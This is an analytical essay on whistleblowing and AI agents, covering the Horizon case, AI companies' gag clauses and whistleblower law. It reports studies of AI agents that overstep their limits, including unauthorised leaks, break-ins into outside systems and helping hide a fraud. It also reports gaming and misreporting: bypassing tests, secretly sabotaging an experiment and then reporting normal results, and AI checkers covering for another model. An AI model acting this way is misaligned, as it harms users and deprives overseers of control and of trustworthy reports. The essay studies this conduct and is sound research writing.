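The doctors could also check the AI's answer against the patient's X-ray or case notes, while a jury in a Horizon case had the computer's total and the operator's denial. If doctors defer to a wrong answer even with independent evidence in front of them, people who have only the AI's own record will probably defer more often. The experiments had no equivalent of the Post Office, which wanted a particular answer.

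### Errors that will not repeat

An AI system's mistakes can be harder to reproduce than a bug in ordinary software. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a false accusation one day and a correct answer the next. The supplier may also have replaced the model by the time a case reaches court. An expert witness who repeats the question and gets the right answer has therefore shown very little about the original answer. Some of Horizon's faults were also hard to reproduce, because they appeared only when a terminal froze or a connection failed, but Fujitsu could at least search a fixed program for the cause.

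AI systems can, however, leave more evidence. An institution can save each question, the documents the system read, the steps it took and the text it wrote while working out an answer. With this log, an operator accused of theft could show that the system had counted the same delivery twice.

A system's written reasoning is its own account of why it acted, so it deserves less trust than the rest of the log, such as the list of files the system opened. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint had evidently changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent.

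Horizon also kept many records, but the operators could not obtain them. An institution that runs an AI system may own the logs, while the supplier keeps the details of how it built and trained the model. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* (2026) says these details may be commercially sensitive and unavailable even to the prosecutors using the system. Defendants would then have to obtain records from two organisations, each with a reason to refuse.

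## Who is left to report when AI agents do the work

Richard Roll could contradict the Post Office about Horizon because supporting the system had been his job. Pav Gill learned of the suspicious accounting at Wirecard from a colleague. If software had been doing Roll's job, or the colleague's, there might have been nobody to speak up.

AI agents are AI systems that use tools such as files, email and code to carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. AI companies are encouraging businesses to give agents access to emails, internal files and workplace tools, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026).

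### Fewer people who know

A large fraud or cover-up usually takes many people. Someone drafts the false contract, someone else books the payment, and others answer the auditor's questions. Most of them are only following instructions, but each learns something and could report it. A manager who can give these tasks to AI agents needs less help, so fewer people find out.

In at least 90 per cent of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault. The study includes only cases that became known, so we can't use it to estimate how many other employees knew and kept quiet. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law article, argues that insiders matter even more once decisions are automated, because outsiders cannot see how an organisation's AI works. But automation may also leave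 fewer insiders who understand what is going on.

Suppose 100 employees know about a fraud, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that someone reports is about 63 per cent. If agents take over most of the work and only 10 employees know, the chance that someone reports falls to about 10 per cent. To restore the 63 per cent chance, each of the 10 would have to be almost ten times as likely to report.

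The real drop could be smaller, because colleagues rarely decide independently and the starting figure of 63 per cent is probably too high. The 10 who remain may also know more, since someone who can search the agents' records might see a whole scheme where a clerk might see only one odd invoice. But they are likely to be the people who instruct the agents, and they may include the culprit.

The remaining staff may also depend on the agents for their opinions. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At several points there were two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The specialists, who did not know this, chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of these decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Asked to justify their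 choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

The specialists did not make a mistake by agreeing, because both options were defensible. But if ten supervisors all use the same agent, and it treats a strange payment as normal, they may all accept the payment for the same reason.

### A hundred copies of one model

If 90 agents running on one AI model replace 90 employees, there will probably be fewer independent witnesses. Employees differ in their consciences, debts and friendships, while the agents have had the same training and often get the same instructions, so they will tend to judge the same evidence in the same way.

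Some copies may still report what others ignore, but only if the model has some tendency to report that kind of misconduct. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it does, in which case each copy has a 10 per cent chance of reporting. Otherwise no copy will report. Any one copy then has a 1 per cent chance of reporting, like each employee in the earlier example, but unlike adding employees, adding copies can never raise the chance of at least one report above 10 per cent.

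| Number who know | Chance that someone reports, independent employees | Chance that someone reports, copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

These figures are invented, but adding copies of the model cannot raise the chance of a report above the chance that the model would report such a thing at all.

Agents can also learn to break rules from each other. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School on agents that write software. The exercises included a faulty automated test, which the agents were told not to bypass but could report. In one experiment, 94 per cent of the agents that saw another agent's successful shortcut broke the rules, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only legitimate work. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11 to 30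 per cent over several rounds after a single planted violation.

Vaid's results also suggest two ways to limit the damage. Warnings from agents that followed the rules slowed the spread. The choice of model also mattered, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. The study has not been peer reviewed. Vaid planted the first violation in most of the experiments, so the study shows how agents react to another agent's misconduct, but not how often misconduct would begin by itself.

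Agents have also misbehaved in large numbers outside such experiments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately estimated that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that roughly 700 took part in a later attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Having so many agents on the board did not prevent the attack.

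### Asking an agent to cheat

An employee who refuses a dishonest order can stop the fraud without reporting it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested what people ask an agent to do and whether the agent obeys.

In the first experiments, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. They earned the reported number in cents for each roll, so a reported 6 earned 6 cents. An honest report of the ten rolls was worth 35 cents, and reporting a 6 every time was worth 60. Some participants reported the results themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it for them.

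| Who reported, and how | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following the participant's rule for each number | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| A program with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as cheats. To cheat by rule, participants had to spell out the lie, such as by telling the program to report every 2 as a 6. With the dial, they could set the program to pursue profit without telling it to misreport.

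The 15 per cent figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random had a 14 per cent chance of being classed as honest. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no good evidence that participants asked AI models to cheat more than they asked other people to. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating from the models than from people.

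The human and AI agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die task and about 60 per cent in the tax task, where the lost tax would have gone to the Red Cross.

Suppose a fraud needs three helpers, each of whom decides independently. If each has a 40 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all three obey is about 6 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, it is about 86 per cent. A manager can replace a helper who refuses, but each person who refuses knows what the manager wanted.

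Warnings against dishonesty made the models more honest, but a general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on most of them in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of each user's instructions, worked best. A company would have to write a separate ban for every kind of cheating it could think of, and a manager who wanted to cheat would leave the ban out.

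The models date from 2023 and 2024, and no one could gain more than 25 cents by lying about the dice. The best evidence on newer models comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulations published by Anthropic. In one of them, an AI agent worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and wanted to keep investors from learning about a $35,000 payment to himself. Another AI system played Marcus, and Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models.

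DeepSeek V4 created or altered company records to hide evidence in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. This is not a fair ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mostly on two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the others might have failed more often in a scenario designed around them. But the differences are large enough to show that some recent models readily help hide a fraud and others usually do not.

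A dishonest manager could therefore look for a compliant model. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

### Observers who paid to object

Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, tested whether witnesses could undo this harm. In their study, 600 people told an agent, either a person or one of three language models, how strongly to put profit before accuracy in reporting die rolls. This time, cheating could cost a charity money. People made more unethical requests of the AI, as they had with the dial in the earlier experiments, and the charity lost more when the agent was an AI.

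Another 300 people saw such instructions and could pay their own money to flag one. A flag cancelled the gain of the person who gave the instruction and benefited the charity instead. Observers were more likely to flag more unethical instructions, and it made no difference whether a person or an AI had received them. The AI received worse instructions, so observers flagged more of them, and the extra flags cancelled all of the added harm.

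This is encouraging evidence that people are willing to object. They did not excuse an instruction to cheat just because it was given to a machine, and they gave up money to stop it.

But the experiment doesn't show that anyone will be in a position to object. The paper's 2025 preprint described whistleblowers as "inside observers", and the observers in the experiment knew as much as an insider because Purcell and colleagues showed them the instruction. In a company whose managers instruct agents privately, the instruction may exist only in a log that few people can open.

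Suppose cheating through AI costs a charity $1,000, and observers who see every instruction would flag enough to recover $600. If they saw only one instruction in ten, they would recover about $60, even though they were just as willing to pay.

The observers also had an easier decision than most insiders. They could read what the person wanted in the instruction, and a flag always worked. Markopolos, by contrast, sent the SEC his case against Madoff three times without success. Apart from the fee for flagging, the observers faced no punishment. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

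### Giving agents a way to report

If AI agents know things that no employee does, an obvious response is to let the agents report them. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay about AI companies, argues that staff may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice misconduct as AI takes over research and development. It proposes that agents doing ordinary work at these companies should have reporting channels and training in how to use them.

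In its main example, an agent is improving the code that trains a model when it discovers that an outside account can open unreleased models. It finds that its own user gave the account access, switched off the alerts and added a way to send data out of the company. Telling the user would warn the culprit, so the agent says nothing to them and sends the evidence to the company's reporting channel.

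Under the draft rules, an agent should consider how likely and how serious the misconduct is, and whether it lacks information that a human employee would have. In another example, an agent notices that someone has removed three cases from a safety test. It finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the removed cases, so it does not file a report. An agent that reported every such change would overwhelm the staff with false alarms.

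*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets out how an institution might handle reports from AI agents. It concentrates on reports about the "producer", the organisation that makes or deploys the agent. A report would normally go first to the organisation's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor, and then to a regulator. In an urgent case the agent could skip the compliance staff. Investigators would check that the claim made sense and that reliable evidence, such as system logs, did not contradict it. Information sent outside the approved channels would count as an unauthorised disclosure.

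They treat reports about the agent's user separately, as exceptions to confidentiality, because otherwise a device in someone's home could end up informing on them. One of their examples is a smart house that calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke in a teenager's room.

The law does not yet clearly cover these proposals. The European Union's directive protects a person who reports wrongdoing, but Slavkovik and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the directive protects an engineer who builds a system that reports it. It is also unclear who would be liable if the system accused someone wrongly.

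Developers do not currently want their models to report people on their own initiative. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic says it saw whistleblowing only where an organisation was deliberately concealing serious harm. It calls this "unintended behavior" and advises against giving the model powerful tools where it may see evidence of serious wrongdoing. Lynch and colleagues quote OpenAI's model rules, which forbid "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)". Under both companies' rules, a model that finds fraud should normally object or refuse to help.

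The proposals are compatible with these rules, because an agent that uses a channel its company has set up is not acting on its own. But if an agent only refuses to help Marcus, the investors remain uninformed, and he can ask another model unless someone reads the agent's records.

### When agents acted without permission

In some of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, agents went further than their developers want. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as Atlas, an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic, with instructions that included doing "the right thing, even when it's hard". The company was about to announce that its new model withstood an attack at a certain strength, but an older test had shown the model failing at a tenth of that strength.

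Atlas first raised the problem with the person in charge of the tests and the team's leader. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, it then wrote to the chief executive, a fictional version of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and would go ahead. Atlas accepted the decision, much as the Thiokol engineers stayed silent once their managers had overruled them.

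Then the company released the model, the person in charge of the tests resigned, and the folder with the old results disappeared. Atlas tried to e-mail outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas then gave a link to the evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher, who was afraid of losing her job. Atlas told her it would not ask her to sacrifice her career, but it also said that outsiders were praising the false result and that it would give her every document if she acted. It helped her write an innocent-sounding question, which she posted in a channel shared with other AI companies.

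Within the story, Atlas was probably right about the test. The outside researchers asked Anthropic to run it again. But Atlas could have been missing something the chief executive knew, and Jenny would have faced the consequences of a mistake. Aengus Lynch, who led the research, told the Bureau it was hard to say who was accountable, because nobody had told Atlas to leak anything and much of what persuaded Jenny came from Atlas.

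Direct leaks were rare. Agents sent confidential information outside the company without permission in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models, including 3 of the 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.7. Lynch and colleagues could not reliably count the cases in which an agent coached a person to leak it.

Maury Shenk, who runs the AI firm Ordinary Wisdom, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. He also suggested that Anthropic benefits from making language models look dangerous. His first point is a good reason not to treat 9 in 260 as an estimate for real offices, though the scenario still shows that such behaviour is possible. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test, and some that recognise one don't mention it.

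A more basic problem is that agents are inconsistent. In the simulation with Marcus, GPT-5.5 helped hide the payment in most runs. In one run it saw the problem and refused to send the false figure. In another, it passed information from his files to the company's lawyer and later warned investors, although Marcus had told it to stop. An honest user whose payment only looked suspicious could have had information disclosed in the same way.

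An agent that acts on its own moral judgement may also deceive the people it works for. In a third simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that it thought would stop another AI model from withdrawing consent to its training. It secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these it replaced a file so that the experiment had no effect, then reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted this only when the project's leader asked whether anyone had made changes.

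### Who controls the reporter

The strongest argument for letting agents report is that one agent may read the contracts, the messages and the ledger, which no single clerk at Enron or Wirecard would have done. An agent also has no salary or career to lose, so the threat of dismissal that silences employees does not affect it.

A company that dislikes an agent's reports, however, can have it retrained or replaced with a different model. Slavkovik and colleagues note that the producer can monitor and modify both an agent's behaviour and its internal workings. An instruction to stop reporting could reach every copy at once. Wirecard, by contrast, pushed Gill out but could not stop him from giving documents to the *Financial Times*.

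The accused company may also control the reporting channel. *AIs as Whistleblowers* acknowledges that a company could covertly sabotage the channel, and that an internal channel may fail when the misconduct involves senior people. At Enron, Watkins's memo reached Kenneth Lay, who had the company's usual law firm look into it. A channel to a regulator would avoid this problem, but a mistaken report could reveal confidential information. Companies have little reason to set up such a channel voluntarily, so the law might have to require one.

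Even an honest company would struggle with the volume of reports. An agent that wrongly reported only one task in a thousand would produce 1,000 false reports for every million tasks, and a company might use AI to read them. Lynch and colleagues tested whether AI can be trusted to do this. They gave models records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on moral grounds, for example because it thought the work would support mass surveillance, and asked only whether Sonnet had followed the order. The correct answer was always no.

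Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74 per cent of cases when the instructions said that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, but in only 3 per cent when they said a "yes" would. Several other Claude models behaved similarly, while GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11 per cent of cases under the first instruction. The records concerned causes that Claude models tend to care about, so the comparison doesn't show that other companies' models are generally more honest. Stricter instructions greatly reduced the errors, as did adding a third answer that let the model decline to judge.

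The experiment still supports the earlier point about copies of one model. If the agent that does the work and the agent that checks it have the same values, the checker may cover for the other. An independent check needs a different model or, better, a person with access to the records.

The safest job for an agent is probably to keep the evidence and show it to several people, including at least one who does not answer to the suspected manager. In the first illustration, showing the evidence to 40 people instead of 10 would raise the chance that someone reports from about 10 to about 33 per cent. The agent should not decide on its own to contact investors or journalists.

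Those people would need the agent's help because they would no longer come across wrongdoing in their ordinary work. Dyck and colleagues thought that coming across it this way gave employees their advantage. Someone who only has permission to read the logs has to go looking for wrongdoing, as an SEC lawyer does. An agent that pointed them to the relevant page of the logs would restore some of that advantage, as long as the company had not set it up to leave that page out.

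## Who has exposed failures at AI companies

AI companies depend on AI more heavily than almost any other institution, so they are an early test of whether insiders, investigators and traders can still expose failures. Their employees have often spoken out since 2024, but mostly to object to decisions that were already public or to warn of dangers that had not yet happened. The clearest secret they exposed concerned the terms of their own contracts.

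### The price of leaving OpenAI

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had departing employees sign a promise never to criticise the company. Willison (2024) reproduces the main passage. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former staff were silent because they had no complaints or because they feared losing their equity.

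Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

Suppose an employee has $2 million in vested equity and sees a one in four chance of losing it if she speaks out. Her expected loss is $500,000, two and a half times the accountant's in the earlier example, and she has no prospect of an award to offset it.

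Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a post quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within days Vox obtained documents that cast doubt on his denial. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. The signatures don't prove that he knew, because a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause. But the threat could work even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, because employees had to decide whether to speak before they could find out if the company meant it.

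In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

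Some of these critics then testified before Congress. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from its Ethical AI team, told a Senate hearing that a potential whistleblower stands alone against a rich company and its lawyers. William Saunders, who had signed the letter, described OpenAI's threat to take equity. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the people who signed the letter or testified have continued their careers, whereas employees who exposed wrongdoing at Meta faced years of unemployment and financial hardship. The AI researchers' rare skills, and the several rivals eager to hire them, may have protected them better than the law did, but a contractor who tests models for a few weeks has neither advantage.

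*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Kokotajlo also estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Like a rise in short interest, a wave of departures is a reason to look harder at a company, but it doesn't show what is wrong. Some of those people may have left for better offers. Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI by then, but he knew the staff and could name the people he counted.

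### A dismissal with two explanations

In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president whose team wrote rules and safeguards for its products. She had told coworkers that she opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had also raised concerns about child safety in the weeks before her dismissal.

OpenAI says it fired Beiermeister for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Futurism. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story using anonymous sources, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

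The timing is weak evidence of retaliation. An executive whose job is to set safety rules will regularly object to product launches, so almost any dismissal would come soon after an objection. It would help to know whether the discrimination complaint came before or after she opposed the launch, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of something similar, but the public doesn't have OpenAI's records. Sayidali and colleagues argue that employees who remain may draw their own conclusion and keep quiet, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is true.

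### Leaving Google DeepMind

Several researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in 2026 because they feared what AI might do. But Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left Google DeepMind that October because she objected to Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries.

Liguori had spent three years working on software to help electricity grids route power. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, from HR NEWS, reports that she learned of Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government when the company fired American employees who had protested against it. She was therefore judging facts that were already in the news. She thinks the attention given to AI systems that might turn on humanity lets executives avoid responsibility for choices they are making now.

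Her objection is more credible to outsiders than an anonymous complaint because she gave up a good job. But a resignation like hers also leaves the company with one fewer person who might notice the next problem and object to it.

Her departure did expose a restriction on criticising Google that the public had not known about. On 21 October she told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise the company for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just quit over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for disclosures that British law protects. Some colleagues found the same words in their own contracts. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes what followed, drawing on the *Washington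 Post*, which saw a contract and interviewed two employees.

Kirsch says he raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and nothing changed. Nine days after he posted it publicly, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had removed the part that applies after employment from the terms for new hires. Existing contracts did not change. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff want the clause removed from those too, because a later executive could decide not to keep an internal promise.

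British law already limits such clauses. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term of a worker's agreement to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety. One employee told the *Post* that an unenforceable clause would serve only to intimidate people. That is probably right about warnings of danger, but much criticism doesn't qualify as a protected disclosure. The act may not help someone who wants to say that a lawful military contract is wrong.

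### Dangers that break no law

American law has a similar gap. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee warning an official in early 2026 that an AI agent might escape from a cybersecurity test and attack another company, as one later did. They say it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee, because private-sector protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing.

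California tried to close the gap with Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which applies to developers of the largest models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law works in two ways.

The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not make misleading statements about those risks. Any employee who reasonably believes the company is breaking these rules can report it as a violation of the law. A researcher who sees managers skip a test promised in the published plan no longer has to show that skipping it is dangerous.

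The second protection covers dangers that involve no rule violation, but only for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They must reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a serious danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

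The institute points out that a danger to 49 people appears not to count. A chatbot that contributed to hundreds of separate deaths over several years would not count either, because the deaths would not be a single incident. The second protection would also not cover Beiermeister's objection to sexual content, so she would have needed to report a breach of some other law.

Earlier drafts were much broader, covering any employee, contractor, board member or officer. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final vote. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details, and his office would not say who had asked for each change. His spokesman said the talks had involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

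Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the companies had legitimate trade secrets to guard. These concerns are reasonable, but excluding contractors is a crude way to address them. Developers often hire outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find it. The law could have protected contractors who report to officials without letting them publish trade secrets.

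The newspaper also says that the law protects employees mostly after harm has occurred. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told it that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The institute reads the law less severely, and its reading seems closer to the text. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof, and can report it before anything goes wrong. Both agree that the high threshold may frighten people into silence, since an employee who misjudges a new kind of risk cannot be sure where a court would draw the line.

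The law does improve reporting inside companies. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates on their response to anyone who uses it, and brief the board on the reports every quarter. Employers must also post notices of these rights at work (Luskin, 2025). Under such a rule, Enron's directors would have learned of Sherron Watkins's memo without depending on Kenneth Lay to tell them.

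But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, takes in that much in under 11 minutes. An employee can also sue for damages, which may deter employers more, but the law doesn't address taking back equity, which OpenAI had threatened to do. California's attorney general also has no obvious mandate to act on a report if nobody has broken a law.

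New York's labour law was already broader. It protects workers, including contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, however few people are at risk. From 1 January 2027 the state's RAISE Act will also require large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents promptly, and will let the attorney general sue those that do not. According to Mondaq, the attorney general, Letitia James, has already asked workers to send confidential reports of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a secure website.

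The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee may be able to report a neglected danger as a breach of that duty. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which California's law does not. The institute thinks this matters around San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI and one could face retaliation for what the other reports.

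The US Congress has been considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act since Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration, where the public might never hear of them.

| Law | Who it protects | Dangers it covers that break no law | Position in late 2026 |
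|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees in safety roles | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds | In force |
| New York's labour law | Employees and contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors and relatives | None as such, but neglecting a serious risk may breach the AI Act | In force |
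| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, current or former | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security | Bill |

The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither route succeeds before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but the bill has supporters in both parties.

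Like the other safety laws, the bill offers whistleblowers no awards. The SEC might still pay an employee who shows that an AI company deceived investors, so American law would reward reporting that deception more generously than reporting a dangerous model.

### How the break-ins came out

In 2026 several developers found that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. The public learned of these cases in different ways.

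| Developer | System entered | Who knew or spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | The victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| OpenAI | A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | OpenAI knew weeks before the Australian authorities |
| Anthropic | Three outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed the cases itself |
| Google | An outside system | Google confirmed the case after a press report |

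Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, but it could not tell who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but had not connected them with the attack until then.

At the end of July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests went back to April, roughly three months before the announcement. Hugging Face had made its own announcement two weeks earlier, and the outcry over a rival's agents gave Anthropic more reason to search its own records. Even so, Anthropic made the cases public itself, which neither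 Enron nor Wirecard did with its false accounts.

The Australian case is more worrying because only OpenAI and the authorities could respond. For several weeks, the people responsible for the portal did not know that anyone had used this route, so they could not check what the agent had seen or whether the route was still open. A developer may need some days to establish what happened and give an accurate warning, but it can tell a victim much sooner that something is wrong.

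A whistleblower may have been the source of the press report about Google. In the other cases, the first public account came from a victim, a developer or a government, and insiders played no visible part. Employees may have reported the failures internally, or they may not have been watching the agents closely enough to notice.

California's incident-reporting rule might not have helped. Developers must tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that breaks into a company and copies its files would usually have to fit another category to be reportable, such as a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Any required report goes to the state, not to the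 victim. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was redrafting a federal bill to widen the reporting of safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

We can't tell from the known cases how many others nobody noticed. An authority could estimate the number if both victims and developers had to report cases to it. Suppose victims report 10 break-ins by AI agents, developers report 20, and 5 cases are on both lists. The developers found half of the victims' cases, which suggests that they find about half of all cases, so the true number is about 40. The two lists together contain 25 cases, so nobody noticed about 15.

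The method assumes that developers are no more likely to notice a break-in when the victim has noticed it too. But a clumsy intrusion is easier for both to spot, so the true number would probably be higher than 40. The estimate is rough, but there is no good way to make one without the two lists.

### Nobody to bet against them

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in came to light, so nobody could sell them short. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, do have traded shares, but DeepMind is a small part of Alphabet, and a failure there might hardly move the share price.

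Betting against a supplier, such as Nvidia, which makes most of the chips on which AI runs, is a poor substitute for betting against an AI developer. If a developer buys 10 per cent of a chipmaker's output and a hidden failure halves the developer's orders, the chipmaker loses 5 per cent of its sales. Strong demand elsewhere might still lift the chipmaker's shares from $100 to $114, instead of the $120 they would otherwise have reached. A trader who sold short at $100 would then lose $14 a share despite being right about the developer. The chipmaker might lose no sales if the developer's customers moved to a rival that used the same chips.

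Nvidia's shares fell heavily in November 2026 for a reason unrelated to OpenAI. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a big Nvidia customer based in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang admitted to an affair and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value over the following days, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump lobbied the directors. A trader who had bet against Nvidia because of doubts about OpenAI's safety would have made a large profit, even though the fall in price was not evidence about OpenAI.

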